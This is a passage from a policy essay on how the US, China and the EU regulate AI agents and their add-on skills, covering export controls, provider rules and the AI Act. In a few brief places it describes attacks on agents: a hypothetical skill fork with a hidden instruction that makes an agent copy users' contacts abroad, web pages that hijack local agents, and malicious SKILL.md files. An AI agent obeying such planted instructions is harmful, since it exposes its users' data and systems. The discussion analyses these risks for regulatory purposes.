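Three days later Lutnick partly relented. A second letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and mentioned its commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with more safeguards. This was probably because Fable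 5 was for the general public, whereas Commerce could approve a short list of organisations for Mythos 5.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first letter to the last. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. He didn't concede that the original order was unlawful, so Commerce could try the same method again. The withdrawal also made the court less likely to decide whether the method is legal.

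### From weights to access

The letters moved the control from weights to access. Under 4E091, an exporter needed a licence to send a copy of the weights abroad or release them to a foreigner. Anthropic's customers sent prompts to Fable 5 over the internet and received answers, but never the weights. By requiring a licence for this access, Commerce treated using a model as a way of exporting it.

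That conflicted with three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. Companies had relied on them for years, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on BIS's website. The firm also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress that would give BIS power over remote access. Its sponsors evidently thought BIS did not already have this power. BIS had also interpreted "release" narrowly. When it revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that merely potential access to technology does not count, because it reveals nothing about the technology.

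Commerce's best answer may be distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, then selling answers is a little like exporting the model slowly. The Harvard Law Review essay replies with the example of object code. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code with great effort, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good reply to the legal argument, but it doesn't reduce the security risk of distillation.

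The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published material. That argument looks weaker, because anyone could use Fable 5 but nobody outside the company could download it or pass it on.

Another theory would bring export law closer to agent packages. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whom the essay cites, has raised the possibility that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for making a controlled item. The same reasoning would apply to a private skill containing that information. Commerce did not use this theory in June, when its letter named the two models but no particular answers.

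While it lasted, the access control affected every package that depended on the two models. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check their internal tools and autonomous agents as well as people who logged in directly, since any of these might send requests to Fable 5. If the Ohio firm had been running metric-recipes on Fable 5, the skill would have stopped working with that model on 12 June, as would every other skill, connector and harness that used the model, in every country. Officials could hardly have achieved this by pursuing the packages one at a time. But the firm could have kept the whole skill and switched its harness the same evening to another model, such as Opus 4.8 or a Chinese open-weight model, though it would have lost whatever Fable 5 did better.

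### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS addressed remote access again in November 2026, this time by controlling the supply of chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been able to rent them in data centres in other countries. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence to supply such chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

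"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. BIS adds together the chips in linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer between them. A data centre that begins serving such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with US headquarters that meet reporting requirements.

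The rule avoids part of the legal difficulty of the June letters because BIS did not have to argue that every remote user receives an export. The licence applies to the chips, and the identity of the remote users is a condition for getting it. Wiley concludes that BIS has substantially narrowed, but not entirely abandoned, its old position on remote access. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements could be challenged.

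The rule does not directly change anything for agent packages. It covers advanced chips, the equipment that contains them, and "associated software and technology", meaning material connected with the hardware. A skill might be covered if it explained how to make one of the chips, but not because it helps an agent work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes its subject as "chips and servers". The only change for AI models is the removal of 4E091.

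The rule could indirectly limit how many agents a Chinese company runs on rented chips, whatever skills it gives them. But it leaves plenty of room for smaller users. A 140-gigabyte open-weight model just fits in the memory of two H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. A company in Shanghai could rent enough chips to run about 380 copies of such a model before its supplier reached the limit. Each copy could serve many agents at once, and the company could give those agents any skill on ClawHub.

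## The view that whoever serves the domestic public should answer: China's rules

American export controls affect agent packages only through models and chips. A government could instead regulate the company that offers an agent to its public. It could then ignore where a package came from, as long as it can hold some firm responsible for the service built on that package. China's main rules on generative AI work this way, although they predate the skill format by more than two years.

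### One firm to answer for the service

Suppose someone publishes a fork of metric-recipes with a hidden instruction that makes an agent copy the user's contacts to a server abroad. Investigators might look for the author for months and find only a username. But if a cooking app in Hangzhou runs the skill for a million people, officials can find the app's owner in an afternoon. The owner can switch the skill off for everyone, probably has logs of what the agent did, and could lose its business licence.

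The owner also chose the skill and could have tested it first. Many countries likewise hold toy importers responsible for a toy's safety, even if the factory is abroad. The rule gives the company a reason to check what it installs. Like a control on models, it also covers translated skills and ones that nobody has written yet.

Unlike export controls on models, this approach doesn't weaken as good open-weight models spread, since a public service needs an operator whichever model it uses. But it works only if the state can enforce its rules against the operator and keep out foreign services that have no local operator. China is unusually well placed to do both because it already licenses websites and blocks many foreign ones.

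### The 2023 Interim Measures

Seven central government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued China's main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August and apply to the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities or other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

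A provider is any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer such a service, including "through programmable interfaces", which covers a cloud company that rents a model to app developers. "Generative AI technology" means models "and relevant technologies" that can generate content. The definitions do not mention agents or skills.

"The public" probably includes a company's customers and suppliers. The law firm Reed Smith, which advises multinationals in China, expects regulators to treat an agent as a public service once a company packages it for either group. An agent that only the company's own staff use would remain internal.

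Most of the duties concern content. Providers are responsible for their models' output as content producers, much as a publisher is responsible for an article. The output must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion or separatism, or spread false and harmful information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must take action, such as limiting or ending the user's access, keep records, and report the case.

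Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. According to Reed Smith, companies that break the AI and algorithm rules risk fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), shutdown orders and the loss of their business licences. A shutdown would be far more serious for a company like Tencent than such a trivial fine.

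These duties suit a chatbot better than an agent. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the model has generated a command, but the harm comes from carrying it out. The Interim Measures do not require providers to limit an agent's permissions or test the tools it uses. The closest requirement is a general duty to provide "safe, stable, and sustained services".

### A mirrored skill, a foreign agent and an agent at home

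When Tencent's SkillHub offers metric-recipes for download, Tencent is probably not providing a generative AI service, because the folder can't generate anything without a model. The definition requires an ability to generate content, even if a regulator argues that a skill is a "relevant technology". But if Tencent runs the skill in an assistant open to the public, it answers for the output, whether the skill came from Ohio or from its own staff.

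Broader internet rules may cover the mirror itself. In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of its 2000 rules on internet information services. According to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the draft would require anyone offering such a service in China to get approval from the telecoms authorities first, and would forbid supporting or helping other people's illegal acts. Wang Limei, a law professor, told CCTV that these services now include apps and agents. A public download site for skills would probably count too.

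Suppose a Californian company offers a recipe agent that people in Shanghai can open in a browser. It is serving the mainland public, so the Interim Measures apply. If the service breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice would mainly mean blocking it. The company would also find it hard to comply from California because, according to Reed Smith, only Chinese companies and foreign companies with a local presence can make the required filings. A foreign provider that needs to file must set up in China or stay out, and officials don't have to examine its skills in either case.

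A Chinese company might instead build its own agent on a foreign model. The company is still the provider, and sending users' personal data to that model may count as a data export. If it does, the company must inform users, get their consent, assess the risks and sign an agreement with the recipient. If the data concern more than 10,000 people or are sensitive, it must also use one of three official mechanisms: a government security assessment, a filed standard contract or third-party certification.

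The last case is someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop and uses it alone. The exclusion for internal use lists only organisations, but this person doesn't need it because the Interim Measures cover only services to the public. Whether anyone else counts as a provider depends on where the model runs.

| Set-up at home | Provider under the Interim Measures |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw with a model rented from a Chinese cloud company | The cloud company, for what the model generates |
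| OpenClaw with a model on a foreign company's servers | The foreign company, whose service the authorities can block |
| OpenClaw with an open-weight model on the user's own machine | Nobody |
| Any of these, opened to strangers as a public chatbot | The user, possibly alongside the model's supplier |

Even in the first set-up, the cloud company controls only part of what happens. It receives the skill's instructions with the user's request and returns the model's output, but the harness on the laptop carries out the actions.

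### The May 2026 Opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, China's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a policy document on agents, usually called the Implementation Opinions. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) gives privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as reasons for the document. It also cites a government target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. The Opinions therefore promote agents as well as restrain them, and much of the text describes uses in fields from farming to the courts.

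Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation of the framework. One item divides decisions into those reserved for the user, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them.

The Opinions don't specify which actions belong in which class. A cooking agent might convert units by itself, ask before ordering flour, and leave changes to the card's spending limit to the user. Harnesses that enforced these classes would partly solve the problem that a skill can use all of its agent's permissions. A malicious fork of metric-recipes, whoever wrote it, could not order anything without the user's agreement.

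Oversight also varies with the use. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where agents may operate, and may require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the document relies on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A home cooking agent would presumably fall under the lighter rules, but the same metric-recipes file could fall under the stricter ones if a hospital copied it to prepare patients' diets.

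The three agencies also plan to explore registration platforms that would list agents' digital identities and declared capabilities. Users could look up an agent's developer, how it runs, its interface protocols and its compliance certificates. This would help people identify a hosted agent, but a declaration could soon be out of date, since a user can add a new skill in seconds. The plan doesn't provide for registering skills.

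The item on supply-chain security applies most directly to agent packages. It calls for stronger management of "model access, API calls, and the use of extension tools". (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) The document doesn't define extension tools, but skills and connectors fit the phrase naturally. The same item proposes security standards for an agent's whole life cycle and a system for sharing warnings. A warning could reach the operator of a Chinese mirror even when a deletion on ClawHub does not.

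The Opinions give distribution platforms a modest role. Officials are to "guide" them towards fair rules, user agreements and privacy policies that define each side's responsibilities. Platforms may also join voluntary credit-rating schemes, which would penalise conduct such as hiding defects. The agencies want more agent stores, but the Opinions don't require a store to review a package before listing it or to remove a dangerous one.

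### Whether the Opinions bind anyone

The Opinions don't directly bind companies. They have no effective date or penalties of their own, whereas the Interim Measures have both. Most items are instructions for officials to explore, study, encourage or guide. The toughest measures, such as filing and recalls, are to follow "laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a regulator needs a legal basis from elsewhere to impose them. The official English report, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the document "implementation guidelines".

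Some accounts nevertheless describe the Opinions as enforceable from 15 July 2026. They have probably confused the Opinions with separate rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect that day. The two are easy to confuse when summaries treat them together. In *China's new AI rules*, for example, Zhao lists agents and humanlike AI among three regulatory developments of July 2026, although the agencies had issued the Opinions in May.

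The Opinions can still influence what people do. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, quoted in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks they are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and major platforms, which need rules for pilots and testing. He expects later legislation to settle the common legal issues. Until then, a state-owned hospital would be unwise to ignore the Opinions when it buys an agent, but someone who writes a skill has little reason to read them.

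### Agents without a service provider

The main objection to the Chinese approach is that an agent on a user's own machine may have no service provider. A person with an open-weight model, a harness and a folder of skills can run the agent without a company. Blocking a foreign website doesn't affect files the user has already downloaded.

Chinese officials have responded partly with advice. Reed Smith reports that researchers and others disclosed nearly 100 vulnerabilities in major agents in the first quarter of 2026. Some let attackers take over a local agent when its user visited a malicious web page. MIIT issued several warnings about deploying agents, recommending that users limit internet exposure, grant as few permissions as possible, check logs and install security fixes. Reed Smith also warns of malicious plugins and SKILL.md files.

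TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published draft guidance on "OpenClaw-like agents" for public comment. Reed Smith links the draft to "shadow agents", which employees use without their employer's approval. It recommends that companies keep a register showing how each approved agent runs, who is responsible for it and what it can access. The employer then takes on much of the role a service provider would have. This could work well in an office, but the guidance was only a draft, and someone using an agent at home has no employer to keep the register.

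MIIT's notice of 6 November 2026 places duties on another identifiable company, the device maker. It covers phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices sold with agents already installed. According to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), the notice provides for risk assessments and more detailed testing before such devices can connect to the network. Before upgrading agents on devices already in use, companies must prepare a plan, have experts assess it and seek comments. App developers are to declare whether they agree to let agents operate their apps.

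The notice deals with part of the objection, since a phone's maker is easy to find even if the agent runs entirely on the phone. It doesn't cover a laptop whose owner has installed OpenClaw. Xinhua's summary mentions no specific rule for skills that users add to a phone later.

On 4 November, the same week, 20 organisations led by a research institute under MIIT launched an industry self-discipline pact at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, including ways to verify agents, defences against malicious exploits, better internal governance and user protection. The founders accepted oversight by industry associations and the public. They include Tencent, which runs SkillHub. Science and Technology Daily also names Douyin, the Chinese sister app of ByteDance's TikTok,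 as a founder. ByteDance supplies the infrastructure for the official ClawHub mirror. The pact could lead to better checks on both mirrors, but none of the eight commitments specifically concerns copied skills.

Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that few people will run an agent entirely by themselves. Most will use an assistant on their phone or rent a model from a cloud company, and anything they publish to a large audience will usually pass through a platform. This reply is good when the danger is illegal content reaching millions of people, which the Interim Measures were mainly written to prevent. It is much weaker when one person can do serious damage from one machine, for example by breaking into a company's network. The police would then have to find that person, and the provider rules would be little help.

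Even when there is a provider, the rules don't settle who pays for the damage. Reed Smith finds no clear answer in existing Chinese law when responsibility is spread among an agent's developer, the model's supplier, the company using it and an employee. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that bears on this question.

### Manus and the control of agent know-how

The Interim Measures protect only the public in mainland China. If ByteDance sells ArkClaw in Southeast Asia, as Claw Times reports, customers there must rely on their own countries' laws. But Beijing has ways to control what leaves the country, and in April 2026 it used one against the agent maker Manus.

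Manus came from a Beijing company founded in 2022, whose engineers reportedly built the early version. It launched in March 2025 as a general-purpose agent that could plan a task and call tools by itself. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. In December it announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal that Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) valued at about $2 billion. By then Manus had 105 employees and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

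On 27 April 2026 the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the decision in a single sentence. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes the order as the first to unwind a completed deal under China's 2021 security review rules.

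An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it was not obvious why Chinese law applied. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, reconstructs the likely reasoning. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments made in the country "directly or indirectly", and the review rules let officials prohibit an investment that affects national security and order the parties to restore the situation that existed before it. The decision referred to the Manus "project" rather than the Singaporean company, so officials may have treated the Chinese research, the staff who moved and the later business as one continuous undertaking. This is an inference, because officials gave no reasons and the law allows no appeal.

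The commerce ministry had said in January that it would also assess the deal under the rules on exporting technology and data. O'Melveny points out that those rules could not have undone a change of ownership. They might not have covered Manus's technology either. The most relevant entry on China's list of restricted technologies includes speech recognition and interfaces for interacting with AI, but Chambers found that it covers them only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. The security review let officials act without showing that any particular software was on the list.

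Manus is relevant to agent packages because it had no foundation model of its own. According to Caixin, the lawyer Zhan Kai thinks its own technology lay in areas such as understanding users' intentions, planning, calling tools and improving memory. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, adds system architecture and the coordination of several models. A harness does much of this. Zhou also believes Beijing saw the company as a strategic asset. If these lawyers are right, China was protecting the know-how that turns other companies' models into a useful agent. American controls on model weights would not have covered that know-how.

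The NDRC's order could reverse the sale more easily than the transfer of knowledge. Meta had owned Manus for about four months and had already integrated its operations, and Meta's engineers would keep what they had learned. In August Manus told users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some data from the period of the deal, which users could back up and restore. It became independent again on 1 September under its three founders. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought it back for $2 billion.

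Beijing blocked the sale of Manus, a leading company, but it encourages developers to share similar kinds of software with the world. The Opinions, which came out 11 days after the Manus order, call on Chinese companies and universities to join open-source projects on agent frameworks and tools, and to increase their international influence. If Manus had published its harness under an open licence before the sale, Meta could have kept using a copy after returning the company.

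## The view that duties should be shared along the supply chain: the EU AI Act

Suppose a chain of shops in Lyon uses an agent to sort job applications. The model comes from a Californian company, and a German company built the office assistant that runs on it. The scoring instructions come from cv-rank, a skill (invented, like metric-recipes) that a stranger in Ohio posted on ClawHub. The agent marks down almost everyone over fifty. The cause could be the model, the assistant, the skill or the way the shops used them.

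The European Union's AI Act divides duties among several parties. It also covers internal use, whereas China's Interim Measures would not cover this agent because the shops use it internally.

### Matching duties to control

The case for sharing duties is that each party controls or sees something the others can't. The Californian company can test its model before release and train it to refuse some requests. The German company decides which actions need a person's approval. Only the shops see the applicants and know who was turned away. If the law put every duty on one party, that party would be responsible for things it cannot check. The shops cannot examine the model's weights, and the Californian company may never hear how the shops use its model.

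Sharing duties can also save work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reproduces sensitive training data. One fix in the model protects every product built on it; without that fix, each developer would need a separate safeguard. But a model's maker cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone connects it to particular tools, so the parties further down the chain have to keep checking for them.

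The duties must also apply regardless of where each party is based. Otherwise the shops could avoid them by hiring a foreign firm to run the same agent. This matters especially in Europe, since most leading models come from the United States and China.

### Roles and reach

The Act's main roles are provider and deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An importer brings a foreign company's system onto the EU market, and a distributor passes a system along the supply chain.

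Most of the heavy duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems for use in eight listed areas, including employment and education. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but a recipe converter is not. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

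The Act covers anyone who places a system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU. A recruitment agency in Ohio that runs cv-rank on its own computers and emails a shortlist to Lyon would be covered, even though the model, the harness and the skill never left Ohio.

Enforcing the rules against the agency would be harder. Gardhouse and colleagues note that authorities can ask internet companies to restrict access to the interface through which people use an AI system. Authorities could block an agent hosted abroad this way, much as China can, but this wouldn't affect software on a computer in Ohio.

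The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have transparency duties. The last exception is broad, because transparency duties apply to systems meant to interact directly with people, including assistants such as OpenClaw.

### Agents and the dates now in force

The Act doesn't define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

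Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus names "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, under a catch-all heading for emerging technologies, but the list sets no separate duties for agents. The amendments matter more for their dates. They took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

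| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI; the Commission's power to enforce the rules on models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
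| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 25, which divides responsibility along the supply chain, is postponed until December 2027. Until then, the shops can use cv-rank without taking on the duties it would give them. High-risk systems already on the market by that date will mostly stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. It is unclear from the amendments whether adding a skill would be such a change.

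### One skill, article by article

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The metric-recipes folder does not infer anything, because its instructions are text and its script multiplies cups by a fixed number. But the agent that reads the folder meets the definition, so the folder becomes part of an AI system when somebody uses it.

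The metric-recipes folder isn't a general-purpose AI model either. Article 3(63) limits that term to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the folder contains no model.

That leaves "tools, services, components, or processes", Article 25(4)'s phrase for things that go into a high-risk system. The Act has no general definition of a component, but a skill seems to fit. This matters only if somebody puts the skill into a high-risk system, such as a medical device that plans patients' diets. The Act attaches no duty to metric-recipes as a component of an ordinary cooking assistant.

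The skill's author is therefore not a provider. ClawHub and SkillHub are not distributors or importers of the skills they host, because the Act defines both roles in terms of AI systems. By contrast, if ByteDance offered ArkClaw, a whole agent, in France, it would be the provider of an AI system, and a French firm that brought ArkClaw to market under ByteDance's name would be its importer.

A harness is harder to classify. Goose cannot infer anything until a user connects a model, so its publisher could argue that Goose is a component. A company that sells a harness with a model already connected supplies an AI system.

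### When a skill turns its user into a provider

Under Article 25, anyone, including a deployer, becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on one, substantially modify one, or change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

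A package as small as a prompt can make a company the provider of a high-risk AI system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs to a general-purpose AI system with a carefully written prompt and getting back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider even though it has made no technical change to the original system. Its prompt does the same job as cv-rank, so the shops in Lyon would probably count as a provider too.

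The table applies Article 25 to the shops, using Schnurr's cases where they fit.

| What the shops do | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Install metric-recipes in the office assistant | Nothing changes |
| Install cv-rank and filter applicants with it | They become the provider because they have changed the assistant's purpose |
| Add a skill for scoring videos to a recruitment system that its vendor assessed only for CVs | They probably become the provider because of a substantial modification |
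| Lower the cut-off score in the recruitment system's own settings | Unclear |
| Let staff summarise CVs with the assistant but rank applicants by hand | Unclear |

The second row depends on what the German company has written about its assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the instructions show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the German company has not properly excluded hiring, it is the provider of a high-risk system and the shops are deployers. If it has properly excluded hiring, the shops become providers when they start to use cv-rank.

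The shops probably couldn't avoid this by splitting the job into separate skills for summarising CVs, scoring them and writing rejections. The draft guidelines also cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*.

Agents can also take on a high-risk task without anyone deciding they should. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changed purposes is "not well-suited" to cases where a general-purpose system with planning and tool use, connected to an organisation's records, starts doing such work by itself. With skills, this could happen through an ordinary request. If cv-rank is among fifty installed skills, a manager who asks for "help with these applications" may trigger it without knowing it exists.

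### What suppliers owe

When the shops become the provider, the German company stops being the provider of that particular system but must still help them comply. Since the amendments, Article 25(2) has stated that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

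A cautious supplier therefore has good reason to exclude high-risk uses everywhere. The shops would then become the provider, with all of a provider's duties for a product they did not build, and the supplier would not have to help them.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a tool or component for it to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The amendments make a breach of either paragraph punishable by a fine.

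Third parties that make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need the agreement. cv-rank's author posted it on ClawHub under the MIT-0 licence, and so has no duty to the shops under this paragraph. If the author had sold them a private version under an ordinary commercial licence, the two sides would need an agreement, even if the text were identical.

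There are sensible reasons for this exemption. The author may not know that the shops exist, and few people would publish skills for free if every download could require a contract. Without the exemption, the shops also could not lawfully use a skill whose author did not reply to them. But free skills make up much of what agents use, and the exemption leaves only the person who installs one to find its faults.

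The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the maker of an open-weight model in China would still need a written agreement with each European company that builds a high-risk system on it. This seems unworkable for a model that anyone can download without asking.

### The one-third test

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of the modified model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission's main test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a guide, the Commission asks whether training the modification took more than a third as many computing operations as training the original model.

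For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, usually falls far short of this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10^20 operations, about one eight-thousandth of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 8 trillion tokens.

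Only training operations count toward this total, as under the American AI Diffusion Rule, and installing a skill involves no training. Installing cv-rank, or even every skill on ClawHub, therefore adds zero operations. A skill that made an agent far better at breaking into networks would also add zero, just as metric-recipes does.

Many modifiers won't know how much computing went into the original model. According to the law firm Freshfields, they can then use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A skill adds nothing towards either threshold.

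Because the one-third figure is only a guide, a regulator could argue that a powerful skill significantly changes a model's capabilities. I would not expect this to succeed, because the test concerns modifications to the model and a skill does not modify it. The European Commission also set the threshold high on purpose, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Even then, their duties cover only the modification, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

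### Tool use in the Code of Practice

Adding tools to a model doesn't make anyone its provider, but the model's original provider still has to consider tools. The Act lets the Commission consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how. The Code is voluntary, but providers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act.

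Under the Code, these providers must test a model in ways that bring out what it can do in practice. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this includes testing it inside larger systems with tools or scaffolding (a harness and similar aids). A company that only asked its model single questions would learn little about how the model behaves over a hundred steps with a web browser. The tests must cover at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold back or restrict the model until better safeguards are in place.

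The Code thus gives model providers some responsibility for packages that other people write. Providers can't test a skill that nobody has written, but the Code calls for a safety margin to allow for uncertainty and later improvements in what AI can do. Providers largely decide how wide that margin should be. A provider that tested its model with the best public skills of March 2026, when ClawHub held about 33,000, would have had to allow for another 32,000 by late June.

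The Commission's AI Office can check these judgements. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Responsibility for agents is split. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises systems that come from the same provider as their model, and national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would generally supervise Claude Code, for example, while a German authority would supervise a German assistant running on Claude.

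### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, applies to software more generally and could cover some packages that the AI Act misses. It requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements", including software sold by itself, to design them securely, check the outside components they use, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. They must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. As adopted, the law applies the reporting duty from September 2026 and most other duties from December 2027.

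These duties suit harnesses and connectors well. A company that sells a harness would have to consider, for example, whether a malicious skill could use it to steal passwords. The duties suit skills less well because the law defines software as computer code. The Python script in metric-recipes is code, but the prose in SKILL.md arguably isn't, even when it is the part that misleads the agent. The law also covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which excludes most people who post a skill for free.

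The law sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop, but authorities can't fine it for failing to do so. A foundation that maintains a popular harness could well be a steward, but the author of cv-rank could not, because a steward must be a legal person such as a company or association.

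Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### Fixed artifacts and many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act fits agents badly. They call its approach "artifact-centric" because it regulates separate technical objects (models and systems) and classifies them largely before they reach the market. But an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which can change long after a regulator or provider has classified it. For example, if somebody installs a connector to the company's bank, a previously harmless assistant may be able to move money, while the legal duties that apply to it may stay the same.

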